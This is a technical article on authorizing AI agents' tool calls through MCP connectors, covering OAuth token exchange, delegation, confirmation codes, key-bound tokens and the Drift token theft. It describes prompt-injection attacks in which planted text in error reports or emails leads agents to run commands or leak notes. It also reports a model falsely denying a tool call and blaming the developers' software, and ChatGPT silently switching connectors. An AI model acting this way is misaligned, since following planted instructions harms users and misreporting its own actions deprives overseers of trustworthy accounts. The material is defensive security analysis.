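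*Beyond OAuth* proposes to derive the limits from the user's request, so that "pay Ben €100" covers everything needed for that task and nothing else. This would spare Ana the separate approvals. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

### Confirming single actions

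A host can instead ask Ana to approve each consequential call, which requires no change to OAuth. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), however, participants who reviewed an agent's actions through runtime prompts still approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond their task (40.3%).

In the study's initial sample of 94 people, those who relied on policies they had written in advance blocked overreach at a rate 25 percentage points lower than those who answered prompts. The size of the gap is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 10 to 40 points) because the policy group had only 16 people.

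Prompts also fail when they don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

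*Options, Not Clicks* tested a system whose "Always Allow" button applies only within a boundary, such as sending email to addresses at one company. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. With 16 participants, the study is better evidence of the design's usability than of how much harm it prevents.

The bank also cannot verify a confirmation shown in the host, because its connector receives the same request whether or not Ana saw a prompt. If the bank needs proof that she approved a transfer, it has to ask her itself, on its own page or through its authorization server, and show the amount and the account there. It can avoid most of these questions by using rule R from the formula to allow small transfers to accounts she has paid before and ask only about the rest.

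## The downstream service: who acts on a request, and with whose authority

Ana's bank can ask her to confirm a transfer on its own page because it runs both the connector and the accounts behind it. The notes company's connector has to read the notes at files.example, so each search crosses two boundaries, and a different service has to check it at each:

| Boundary | Sender | Service that checks | Question for the check |
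|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to connector | Ana's client | notes.example | May Ana, through this assistant, search these notes? |
| Connector to downstream service | The notes connector | files.example | May the notes connector read these files, and for whom? |

files.example has no way to find out how carefully the connector checked Ana's token, or whether it checked at all. It can judge only the credential that the connector sends.

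The Model Context Protocol has detailed rules for requests coming into a connector but only brief ones for requests going out. They forbid a connector to forward the client's token, but allow it to act as an OAuth client of the downstream service, with a separate token from that service's authorization server. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (2025), a developer's blog post, objected that the June 2025 revision forbade forwarding without offering a standard alternative, and that even official connectors therefore couldn't comply. The current text still leaves the operator to work out how to get the separate token.

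### Three ways to reach files.example

The notes connector could forward Ana's token, use one account of its own for every user, or get a token that names Ana and works only at files.example. The last column of this table covers the case where the connector fails to check whether the caller may open the notebook.

| Design | What files.example receives | What its log records | What a hostile caller gains |
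|---|---|---|---|
| Token passthrough | Ana's own token | Ana, apparently through her assistant | Whatever the token they hold permits, with the connector's network address in place of their own |
| One service account | The connector's credential | The notes connector, for every user | Every customer's files |
| Separate token for each user | A token for files.example with Ana as its subject | Ana, and the connector too if the token names it | Only the files that files.example lets that caller open |

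Passthrough lets files.example apply Ana's own rights without the connector having to know what they are. But if her token has only one audience, passthrough works only when one of the two services skips its audience check. If the audience is the notes connector, files.example should reject the token, and if it is files.example, the connector should reject it. A token that lists both would pass both checks, but then either service could use it at the other.

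Someone who has stolen a token for files.example could send it through such a connector, and any limits that files.example sets on unfamiliar callers would apply to the connector instead of the thief. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, the connector may also be unable to tell its clients apart, because another service issued their tokens and the connector may not be able to read them. The connector's operator could also be hostile, since an operator who receives a token for files.example can use it there directly for anything the token permits.

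Developers still build connectors that forward the client's token to the downstream API. rmcp-openapi-server, which offers an existing web API as MCP tools, did this with the client's `Authorization` header. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an issue in the project's tracker, describes the conflict but also raises problems with making the program an OAuth client itself. A general-purpose converter has to work with any API, and its developers can't register it in advance with every login service.

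### One account for every user

A service account is an account that belongs to a program. The operator creates one at files.example, gives the connector its password or key, and has no further sign-ins to arrange. Like Hardy's compiler, the connector then uses its own authority to carry out other people's requests.

GitHub Security Lab describes this failure in a server that offers AI chat through an API. The server didn't check whether a user had permission to use the tool named in the request. It called the tool with a token stored on the server, so the call ran with the server's privileges. An AI agent the lab developed found the flaw, and two members of the lab's team reviewed it.

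A shared account is reasonable if every caller may see the same data, such as a company handbook. As with the shared Slack login, it can also be safe for private data if the connector checks each user's rights, but that usually means the connector keeps its own copy of files.example's access rules, which goes out of date. If Ana's employer removes her from a folder at files.example on Monday, the connector will keep serving her its contents until someone updates the copy.

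Some operators add Ana's name to each request the connector makes for her, for example in a header, so that the log at files.example shows whom the connector was serving. This helps an investigator, but files.example can't verify the name. If a bug in the connector attaches Ana's name to Ben's search, files.example will log the wrong name without detecting the error.

### A token for Ana at files.example

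The connector can get a separate token for Ana by sending her to sign in at files.example, where it acts as an ordinary OAuth client. It stores the tokens under her issuer and subject, and it needs the per-client consent page described earlier. This works even if files.example is unrelated to login.example. But Ana has to sign in twice, and she may pick her personal account at files.example after using her work account for the connector. The connector also accumulates tokens for everyone who has ever connected, and an intruder could steal them all.

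If files.example accepts tokens from login.example, the connector can trade the token it has just received for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define the method, called token exchange. Suppose that Ana has by now granted editing as well as reading. Her assistant sends the connector this token:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://notes.example/mcp",
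  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "scope": "notes:read notes:write",
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "may_act": { "sub": "https://notes.example/mcp" }
}
```

The `may_act` field is new here. With it, login.example records that the notes connector may act for Ana. After verifying the token, the connector takes the role of a client and sends its own request to login.example (line breaks added, special characters left readable):

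```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Authorization: Basic bm90ZXMt...
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://files.example/api
&scope=notebooks:read
&subject_token=eyJhbGciOi...
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=eyJ0eXAiOi...
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
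```

The subject token is the one Ana's assistant sent. The actor token is a signed token about the connector itself, and the `Authorization` header contains the connector's identifier and secret. login.example then has four things to check:

1. The identifier and secret belong to the notes connector.
2. Both tokens are valid, and Ana's names the notes connector as its audience.
3. The connector may act for Ana, according to `may_act` or the server's own policy.
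4. The connector may have `notebooks:read` at files.example.

RFC 8693 leaves client authentication up to each deployment, but warns that without it, anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for others. It also leaves the exact tests for a valid token to the authorization server, so the operator decides whether to make the audience comparison in the second check. Without that comparison, a service could exchange a token it had obtained that was meant for another service.

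If everything passes, login.example returns a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://files.example/api",
  "client_id": "notes-connector",
  "scope": "notebooks:read",
  "exp": 1796116860,
  "act": { "sub": "https://notes.example/mcp" }
}
```

The new token's subject is still Ana. Its audience is files.example, so it does not work at the notes connector. The connector only needed to search, so it left out the right to edit. The `act` field identifies the connector as the actor, the party using Ana's authority. The new token expires at 09:21, one minute after the exchange, while Ana's own token lasts until 10:00.

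The scope is narrower only because the people who run login.example and files.example chose to make it so. A scope name has meaning only within one service, so login.example needs a rule for translating `notes:read`. If files.example offered only a general `files:read`, the exchange would turn permission to read notes into permission to read Ana's tax returns, which RFC 8693 doesn't forbid.

The connector should also request access to one service at a time. A request that names two services and two scopes covers every combination, so requesting "read" and "write" for both files.example and a calendar service would include four permissions, even if the connector needed only two.

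Trading a token doesn't cancel the original, and the standard creates no lasting link between the two. If Ana revokes her assistant's access at 09:20:30, the traded token can still work until it expires at 09:21. This is a good reason for the authorization server to give it a short lifetime and no refresh token. The connector can reuse the token within that minute if a search needs several files. Because the connector keeps no long-lived tokens for its users, an intruder could trade only tokens that arrive during the intrusion or that the connector has carelessly stored.

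### Delegation and impersonation

The new token names both Ana and the connector, so this is delegation. If login.example left out `act`, the connector would be impersonating Ana. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe an impersonator as indistinguishable from the person being impersonated, within the rights the token covers.

| | Delegation | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Ana | Ana |
| `act` | The notes connector | Absent |
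| Entry in the log at files.example | Ana, through the notes connector | Ana |
| Rule that files.example can apply | "The notes connector may never delete files" | Only rules about Ana |

In the worked example of impersonation, the request has a subject token but no actor token, so it can't produce delegation. A developer who copies this shorter request may unintentionally lose the record of the actor.

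With delegation, files.example can limit the connector as well as Ana. If A is the set of actions it allows the actor, then, in the notation of the previous section:

`allowed = G ∩ U ∩ A`

Suppose an attacker takes over the notes connector. If A is restricted to reading, files.example would refuse to delete Ana's files, even if login.example had mistakenly granted the connector a broader scope. Impersonation lacks this protection because the formula then has no A.

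Impersonation is still useful because many older services don't read `act`. A service can sometimes work out the actor from `client_id`, which here contains `notes-connector`, but several programs may share the registration it identifies. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness proposes separately identifying the registration in `client_id`, the person who gave the authority in `sub` and the software using that authority in `act.sub`.

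### When another connector or agent joins

Some of Ana's notes are photographs of handwriting. Suppose the notes connector passes these to a text-recognition connector at `https://scan.example/mcp`, which fetches the pictures from files.example itself. The notes connector trades Ana's token for one whose audience is scan.example, and scan.example trades that for one whose audience is files.example. The token that finally reaches files.example has one actor inside another:

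```json
"sub": "user-4821",
"act": {
  "sub": "https://scan.example/mcp",
  "act": { "sub": "https://notes.example/mcp" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Under RFC 8693, files.example must decide whether to allow a call using only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, though it may log the earlier actors. A company that wants to keep a connector out of every chain must therefore have the authorization server refuse the token exchange.

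The standard also doesn't require each exchange to narrow the permissions, so the operator of login.example has to make sure that scan.example can't exchange a token that allows reading pictures for one that allows editing them. Otherwise, adding a connector to the chain may add authority that Ana never granted.

The record of who acted on a request is also incomplete if any step omits an identity. If scan.example reads files through a service account, files.example gets a valid credential for scan.example but nothing that identifies Ana or the notes connector. If login.example leaves out `act` in one exchange, the log is missing an actor. Even a complete chain shows only which parties passed the request along, not whether the request was necessary. For example, scan.example could have asked for a picture that Ana's search didn't need.

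A second agent that uses Ana's token doesn't appear in the chain, because no exchange takes place. Even if the agent has its own identity, products may record the actor in different ways. McGuinness points out in an April 2026 draft that no common profile covers the several kinds of token such a chain may use. The draft, which is an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, would also add a field classifying the actor, so that a service could apply separate rules to agents and ordinary programs.

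### When a company vouches for the user

Ana's employer uses dozens of connectors. With ordinary MCP sign-in, each employee would have to approve each connector, and the security team would have no central record of the approvals. Enterprise-managed authorization moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service where employees already sign in. *Identity assertion*, part of the Model Context Protocol Python SDK documentation, explains that the provider signs a short-lived statement that a specific user may reach a specific MCP server through a specific client.

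The statement is an identity assertion grant, in full an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant or ID-JAG. If the employer's provider is at `https://sso.company.example`, Ana's assistant obtains a token for the notes connector in these steps:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant through sso.company.example, and the assistant receives an identity token.
2. The assistant sends the identity token back to sso.company.example in a token exchange request, asking for a grant for the notes connector.
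3. sso.company.example applies the administrator's rules, for instance about Ana's department, and signs the grant.
4. The assistant sends the grant to login.example, which verifies it and returns an ordinary access token for the notes connector.

Ana sees no consent page for the connector. The grant from step 3 might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://sso.company.example",
  "sub": "ana-0172",
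  "aud": "https://login.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "resource": "https://notes.example/mcp",
  "scope": "notes:read",
  "exp": 1796117100
}
```

Its audience is the authorization server, so the notes connector must refuse it as an access token. Stytch, a company that sells sign-in services, lists the checks made in step 4 in its documentation, *Cross App Access (XAA) Flow*. The issuer must match a provider that the organisation has configured, and the signature must match that provider's keys. The audience must include Stytch's own issuer address for the project, and `client_id` must match the application making the request. Finally, Stytch looks up which member of the organisation `sub` refers to.

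That last lookup has to check the issuer as well as the subject, because login.example may serve many companies. If the service searched all its customers' accounts for `ana-0172`, another company's administrator could create an employee with the same identifier and receive Ana's access. Stytch avoids this by looking for a match on the same provider connection and then among the members of the same organisation.

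The Model Context Protocol maintainers declared enterprise-managed authorization stable in June 2026, a year after Parecki (2025) proposed it in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*. It is an extension, so a client or connector can follow the core protocol without supporting it. The grant it relies on is specified in *ID JWT Authz Grant* (Parecki and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft of the IETF's OAuth group whose March 2026 version was set to expire on 3 September. Stytch still calls the grant a draft specification, so its details may change for products that already use it.

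| Part | Support reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identity provider | Okta at launch; Keycloak, an open-source identity server, by September |
| Client | Claude, Claude Code and Cowork from Anthropic; VS Code from Microsoft |
| Connector | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase at launch; Datadog, Notion and Slack later |

The later connectors come from a blog post by WorkOS, which sells a product in this area, and the Keycloak entry comes from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*. The lists are short, and according to the charter of the Model Context Protocol group for adopters, the flow is useful only if the provider, the client and the connector's authorization server all work together. A company that uses Okta and Claude still has to connect any unsupported service in the old way.

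The case for central approval is strong inside a company. An administrator can review a connector once and remove access in one place, and employees can't connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But an administrator's error affects everyone in the group, and employees see no consent page where they might notice it. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes approval by the individual user as ideal for consumer applications.

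The grant also covers access only to the notes connector, which still needs a credential to call files.example. It could use the same kind of grant there if Ana also signs in to the notes service through her employer and files.example accepts the employer's provider. Otherwise the company may have a record of who reached the notes connector, while the log at files.example shows only one service account.

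### Which connector the host calls

All of this assumes that the call reached the right connector to begin with. The model doesn't generate a web address. It generates the name of a tool, and the host looks up which connection the name belongs to. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The host therefore needs more than the name:

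```python
# A later connector silently replaces an earlier one
routes[tool.name] = connection

# The host's own label keeps them apart
routes[connection.label + "__" + tool.name] = connection
```

If Ana's host used the first line, the travel planner could offer a tool called `search_notes` and receive the text of her searches. It wouldn't get her token for the notes connector, because the host runs a separate client for each connector. The specification recommends a prefix like the one in the second line. The host should choose the label and tie it to the address Ana approved, since a connector can declare any name.

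Prefixing tool names stops the host's code from confusing two tools, but the model can still pick the wrong one. `notes__search` and `trips__search` may have nearly identical descriptions, and a hostile operator can write a description that makes its tool look like the better choice. The specification advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent leaks. The host should also show the destination, because a query like "search for Lisbon" may be harmless to send to one server but not to another.

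The wrong choice can involve two connections to the same server. AldiPower's *Security* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum dated 5 November, reports such a case in ChatGPT. The user had enabled two connectors to one MCP server, one added by hand in developer mode and one from the app directory. Each had its own OAuth client, so they reached the server as two applications acting for one person.

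The user asked for an action that needed confirmation, and ChatGPT called a confirmation tool through one of the connectors. It then made the follow-up call through the other. According to the post, that call carried a one-time confirmation code from the first connector's widget (the small interface it displays in the chat), and ChatGPT didn't tell the user it had switched connectors. This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how often such switches happen.

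Checking identity and audience wouldn't detect the switch. Both connections are to the same server for the same user, so their tokens should have the same issuer, subject and audience, and may have the same scope. Only `client_id` differs, and that is no reason for a server that allows both applications to refuse either token.

Asking the model what happened is a poor way to investigate. In another post on the forum, *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*, developers building their own agent software report finding that a model had requested a tool called `crawl`, then generated text denying it and blaming their software for misrouting a call to `ci_exec`. A host should log each tool name exactly as the model generated it, with the address and client identifier the host used for the call.

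### Tying a confirmation to one call

Suppose the notes connector asks Ana to confirm before it deletes a notebook, and gives her assistant a one-time code to return with the deletion. The connector has to decide which facts to store with the code. Leaving any of these out allows a different mistake:

| Fact missing from the record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Action | Ana confirms deleting an old draft, and the code deletes her journal |
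| User | A request from Ben succeeds with Ana's confirmation |
| Client | Ana confirms in one application, and another carries out the deletion |
| Connector | A test copy of the connector that shares the same database issues a code, and the real one accepts it |

The connector must therefore bind the confirmation to all four, and accept it once, within a few minutes. In outline:

```python
def binding(token, tool, arguments):
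    return (MY_ADDRESS,
            token["iss"], token["sub"],
            token["client_id"],
            sha256(canonical(tool, arguments)))

def ask(token, tool, arguments):
    code = random_value()
    store(code, binding(token, tool, arguments), minutes=5)
    return code

def perform(token, tool, arguments, code):
    if take_once(code) != binding(token, tool, arguments):
        reject()
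    run(tool, arguments)
```

The `canonical` function writes the tool name and arguments, excluding the code itself, in a fixed order so the same action always gives the same hash. The record must contain everything that affects the result, such as the notebook's identifier and not just its title, because two notebooks can share a title. If the connector uses `requestState` instead of a database, its keyed hash should cover the client and the connector's address as well as the user and the request.

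With this check, a follow-up call like the one in the forum post would fail because the second connection has a different `client_id`. Ana would have to confirm again, but that is a small nuisance compared with one application performing an action she approved in another. The check only works if the two connections have different identifiers. Ana's assistant uses the address of one metadata document as its `client_id` everywhere, so a server couldn't distinguish two connections that the assistant opened for the same account.

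Only the host can prevent a switch between connections in that case. It should record which connection produced each widget and each code, and send any follow-up only through that connection. If the connection is gone, the host should restart the action rather than look for another tool with a similar name.

The host's record is also the only protection against sending a code to the wrong operator. If the host sent the notes connector's code to trips.example, the notes connector would receive no request to reject. The binding would still limit the damage, because the planner's operator could not use the code without a valid token for the notes connector, issued to Ana's assistant in her name.

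## Harmful calls that pass every check

Every check so far compares two values, such as a token's audience and a connector's address. A call is valid if it passes them all, meaning that it has reached the connector the user approved, its token identifies a known user and application, lists this connector as the audience and permits the action, and the downstream service accepts the connector's own credential. A call is wanted if the user would agree to it knowing exactly what it does. The damage comes from valid calls that the user doesn't want. When a wanted call is invalid, as when Ana's token expires just before a search, it does her little harm.

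Suppose the notes connector receives this call with Ana's token:

```json
{"name": "search_notes", "arguments": {"q": "passport"}}
```

| What led to the call | Sender | Valid | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asked for her passport number | Her assistant | Yes | Yes |
| Someone found her token in a log | Another program | Yes | No |
| Her assistant read a web page that contained an order to look it up | Her assistant | Yes | No |
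| Ana asked, and the connector's operator keeps a copy of the result | Her assistant | Yes | The search, but not the copy |

The four requests can be byte-for-byte identical. No field records what Ana wants, so the connector cannot check whether a request matches it.

### The stolen Drift tokens

Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, makes Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Like an MCP connector, Drift was an outside company's program that held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at another service, though it was not an MCP connector in these cases.

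*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's threat intelligence team, describes how an intruder used Drift's tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The exports ran from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The intruder then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The team found no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost nothing.

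Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline:

| August 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the Drift integration's credential |
| 13th to 16th | The intruder studies the records, the limits on requests and the number of support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | The intruder exports the text of the support cases in just over three minutes and deletes the export job |
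| 20th | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce for all its customers |
| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Salesforce had received a genuine credential for an integration that Cloudflare had approved. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs and found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them.

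The requests did come from unfamiliar network addresses, and Cloudflare recommends restricting the addresses from which an integration can connect. Such a rule has to list the integration's own addresses, because allowing its whole cloud provider can also admit an intruder. One address used against Cloudflare belonged to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where Drift also ran, so a rule that allowed all of AWS would have let the intruder in.

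Narrower permissions would have limited the loss. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which doesn't obviously require exporting every past support case.

### Tokens that work only with a key

IETF's *RFC 9449* defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a key pair, so that holding the token is no longer enough to use it. Ana's client would generate the pair, keep the private key, and send login.example the public key when it requests a token. login.example then writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token:

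```json
"cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." }
```

With each call, the client sends the token and a new signed proof:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: notes.example
Authorization: DPoP eyJhbGciOi...
DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOi...
```

The proof contains the public key in its header and these fields in its payload:

```json
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bK...",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://notes.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796118000,
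  "ath": "fUHyO2r2..."
}
```

The connector verifies the proof's signature and checks that the key's fingerprint matches the one in the token. It also checks that `htm` and `htu` match the request's method and address, that `iat` is recent, and that `ath` is the hash of the token. Someone who copies only the token from a log can't produce a proof. But the connector must refuse a key-bound token that arrives without one, or the token works like any bearer token.

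The remaining field, `jti`, is a random identifier that lets the connector detect a proof it has already seen. This check matters more in MCP than in many other interfaces because every tool call is a POST to the same address and the proof doesn't cover the request body. Someone who captured a recent proof and its token could attach both to a different tool call, and only the record of used identifiers would stop them.

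Mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 adapts for OAuth, proves possession when the connection opens. The client presents a certificate, and the connector compares its fingerprint with the one in the token. This suits a program on a company's server, such as the nightly job, but is awkward for Ana's desktop assistant because every installation would need a certificate. A proxy that decrypts traffic in front of the connector also has to pass on the certificate's details.

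According to the subtitle of WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), key-bound tokens make theft "a non-event". That is roughly true when a token leaks through a log, but much less so when an intruder reaches the machine that holds the key. If Salesforce had tied Drift's tokens to keys, the result would have depended on where Drift kept the keys. An intruder could have copied keys stored beside the tokens. If the keys had been in hardware that never releases them, the intruder could have used them only while inside Drift's systems.

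### Short lifetimes and revocation

A short-lived access token limits how long a thief can use it, but the Cloudflare export would have finished before a five-minute token expired. The intruder had also stolen refresh tokens, so expiry alone would not have ended the access.

Authorization servers can protect refresh tokens by rotating them. Each time Ana's client uses its refresh token, login.example issues a new one and cancels the old one. If a thief and the client both use the same token, the second attempt reveals that the token was copied, and login.example can cancel the whole series. It can't distinguish the thief from the client, so Ana has to sign in again. Rotation doesn't detect a theft if the client never uses its token again, for example because Ana has stopped using the assistant.

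Revocation depends on someone noticing the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens in one step, three days after the intruder had taken Cloudflare's data, but they could do this only for Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens itself and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

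The July 2026 security rules of the Model Context Protocol require only some of these protections:

| Protection | Status |
|---|---|
| Secure storage of tokens | Required of clients and connectors |
| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Rotation of refresh tokens | Required for public clients, which have no secret |
| DPoP | Not mentioned |
| Mutual TLS | Not mentioned |

RFC 9700, OAuth's general security guidance, recommends key-bound tokens, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance refers developers to that RFC. The MCP maintainers' August 2026 roadmap lists finalizing DPoP, a method of binding tokens to keys, and promoting its adoption as future work. In late November, MCP's list of accepted and final proposals included none on DPoP. A company that runs the client, the connector and the login service can adopt DPoP now, but an assistant can't rely on unfamiliar connectors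 to support it.

### Instructions planted in data

Tying Ana's token to a key doesn't prevent a harmful call from her own assistant, because the assistant has the key. The assistant might send such a call if it reads text that contains instructions and the model follows them.

Forkast reports that Tenet Security disclosed an attack called "agentjacking" in June 2026. The attack used services connected through MCP, such as Sentry, which collects software error reports, to make coding agents run unauthorized commands. In a demonstration, it succeeded in 85% of attempts across products including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI. That figure doesn't measure how many users have been attacked.

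An error report can contain text from outside the company, since a program may record whatever input made it fail. The connector that delivers the report can still be genuine, and the developer's agent can be authorized to read it. A narrower Sentry token would have made little difference, because the attack only needed the agent to read from Sentry. The harm came from commands the agent ran with the developer's permissions, which a Sentry token doesn't control.

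Limits on the commands would have helped more. If the host ran them in a sandbox without access to credential files or the open internet, a planted command could damage the project but would have trouble stealing secrets. A prompt showing each command's effect would let the developer refuse it, but people approve most prompts, and many harmful commands look routine.

The same thing can happen entirely through connectors. If a stranger emails Ana and her assistant reads the message through a mail connector, planted text could lead the assistant to search her notes and send the results to the stranger. Both connectors would receive valid calls. For each connector, `allowed` is the set of actions left after the scope, the user's rights and the connector's own rules. A planted instruction can reach everything in the union of these sets:

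`reach = allowed(1) ∪ allowed(2) ∪ ... ∪ allowed(n)`

Permissions are more dangerous in combination than individually. An assistant with five connectors that read private data and three others that send messages has 15 routes by which data can leave, one for each pair. The authorization server for a notes connector handles only the permission to read, and the one for a mail connector handles only the permission to send, so only the host can detect that one program has both.

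Unlike a connector, the host can therefore block the tools that send data out once the model has read text from outside, or ask Ana before using them. Always blocking them would be safe, but it would prevent ordinary jobs such as summarizing an email and replying to it. A better rule would let the assistant reply to the sender but require Ana's approval before it includes anything from her notes.

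Under the July 2026 revision, a connector can also ask for confirmation by answering a tool call with a question, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before running queries that would delete data. The maintainers also now require, rather than recommend, that connectors ask questions only while handling a request from the client.

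Model Context Protocol (2026) concludes in the release candidate's announcement that every such prompt traces back to something that users "(or their agent) started". The words in brackets matter because a planted instruction can make the agent start the request. The prompt can still help if it states the effect of the call. If Ana had asked for a summary, she would probably notice a prompt about deleting 214 notes, but she would have less reason to stop at one about sending an ordinary-looking email.

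### When the connector's operator is the problem

In the Drift case, the problem for Salesforce was stolen tokens, but the problem for the customers was that they had trusted an operator that had lost control of its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that investigators found an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

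According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), Salesloft stored deployment secrets in GitHub, so anyone who took over the GitHub account had a way into AWS. Customers who enabled Drift made their own security depend on Salesloft's cloud, although most probably saw only an approved application in Salesforce. A customer who checked Drift's identity and permissions in July would have found nothing wrong.

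A key-bound token doesn't protect users from its legitimate holder. If the operator of the notes connector turns dishonest, its requests to files.example will still carry the right key and credential. The operator also sees every search and result, can change the connector's behaviour after Ana has approved it, and can put instructions for her assistant in the results.

Users can limit what a dishonest operator gets, and the design of a connector's downstream access can greatly limit what an intruder gets. Suppose a connector has 10,000 users, 200 of whom make a call in a given hour. If it stores a long-lived token for each user, an intruder who gets in for that hour can take all 10,000 tokens. If it exchanges each incoming token for one that lasts a minute, as in the earlier example with files.example, the intruder can act for only about 200 users. The difference shrinks the longer the intruder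 stays, and exchanging tokens offers little protection against a dishonest operator, who can wait until every active user has made a call.

Removing a connector from the assistant may not end its operator's access to a user's accounts. If Ana removes the notes connector, her client deletes its token for that connector, but the operator may still hold a refresh token for her account at files.example, which she has to revoke there. Similarly, enterprise-managed authorization lets administrators control which connectors employees can use, but it doesn't cancel credentials that an operator has already obtained elsewhere.

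In response, Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account in Salesforce, revoked the integration's client ID and secrets, and removed Salesloft's software from its own systems. It then disconnected every other outside integration from Salesforce, reconnected them with new secrets, and began replacing those secrets weekly. Weekly replacement helps against a thief who saves a credential for later, but this intruder exported the data only five days after first logging in. Cloudflare also recommends alerts for large exports. An alert on a chat agent that suddenly downloads every support case could have caught the theft in progress if it had triggered within about three minutes.

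### Whether the stateless revision moves security duties to developers

In the September 2026 VentureBeat opinion article *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) attributes much of this risk to the July revision. Kale argues that removing sessions shifts enforcement from the protocol to the developers and operators who use it. The handles that replaced sessions pass through the conversation as ordinary text, so Kale concludes that planted instructions can give an attacker a valid handle, which then works as a credential.

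The specification's text doesn't support this as stated. The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 guidance already required connectors that implement authorization to verify every request and forbade them to use sessions for authentication. It also recommended that connectors store session data under both the user's ID and the session's ID. The July 2026 guidance repeats these rules almost word for word for handles. Under both versions, the connector's developer has to do the checking.

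A handle therefore works as a credential only at a connector that breaks the rule or has no sign-in. A correct connector rejects Ana's handle when it arrives with Ben's token. The same check protects Ana if planted text gives her assistant an attacker's handle, because that handle isn't stored under her name. The check can't stop a planted instruction that gets her assistant to use Ana's own handle with her token. Sessions didn't stop that either, since the client attached the session ID to every call, regardless of what prompted it.

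In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, Alexander (2026) calls the effect "a change in exposure surface, not a new class of vulnerability". As evidence, Alexander cites CVE-2026-52869, a Python SDK flaw that let one user into another's session. So sessions had not provided the protection that Kale fears losing.

Few connectors relied on session IDs. A language model classified a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP server repositories. Of these, 90.0% made no reference to the session ID in their own code, 2.5% used it to store application data, and 0.5% tied sign-in data to it. The sample shows how many developers have to rewrite something, but not how many will now create handles for the first time.

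Kale's argument about where mistakes will happen is stronger. Session IDs travelled in a header that the model didn't see, but handles appear in chat logs, instructions to other agents and text that users copy. Backslash Security, a vendor that made the same argument in May, adds that each developer will validate handles differently. Alexander's proposal describes its advice on handles as non-binding, and the current guidance only recommends storing them under the user's ID.

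The maintainers fixed CVE-2026-52869 by correcting the session check once, in the SDK, and every connector that upgraded got the fix. They can't do the same for handles, because nothing in the protocol marks an argument such as `export-7f3a` as a handle. *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, published by Descope, which sells identity services, says the hijacking risk has moved into code that nobody thinks to examine, since a handle looks like a business record.

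Descope gives another example. When a connector sent a user to an outside sign-in page, the November 2025 protocol supplied an identifier for that interaction, and documentation for two of the SDKs showed developers using it as the OAuth `state` value. The July revision removed the identifier, so developers now have to create their own `state`, store it with the verified user and check it when the browser returns. A developer who misses this change could lose protection against a sign-in started by someone else.

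The revision also moves duties the other way. SDK maintainers can build in the new issuer checks on sign-in responses and stored credentials. Requests must name the tool in a header, so a company gateway can block a tool without reading the body. Connectors must reject requests whose header and body don't match. The header partly addresses Kale's concern that network tools can't detect what agents do, but a gateway that reads only the header will still miss the handle, which is in the arguments.

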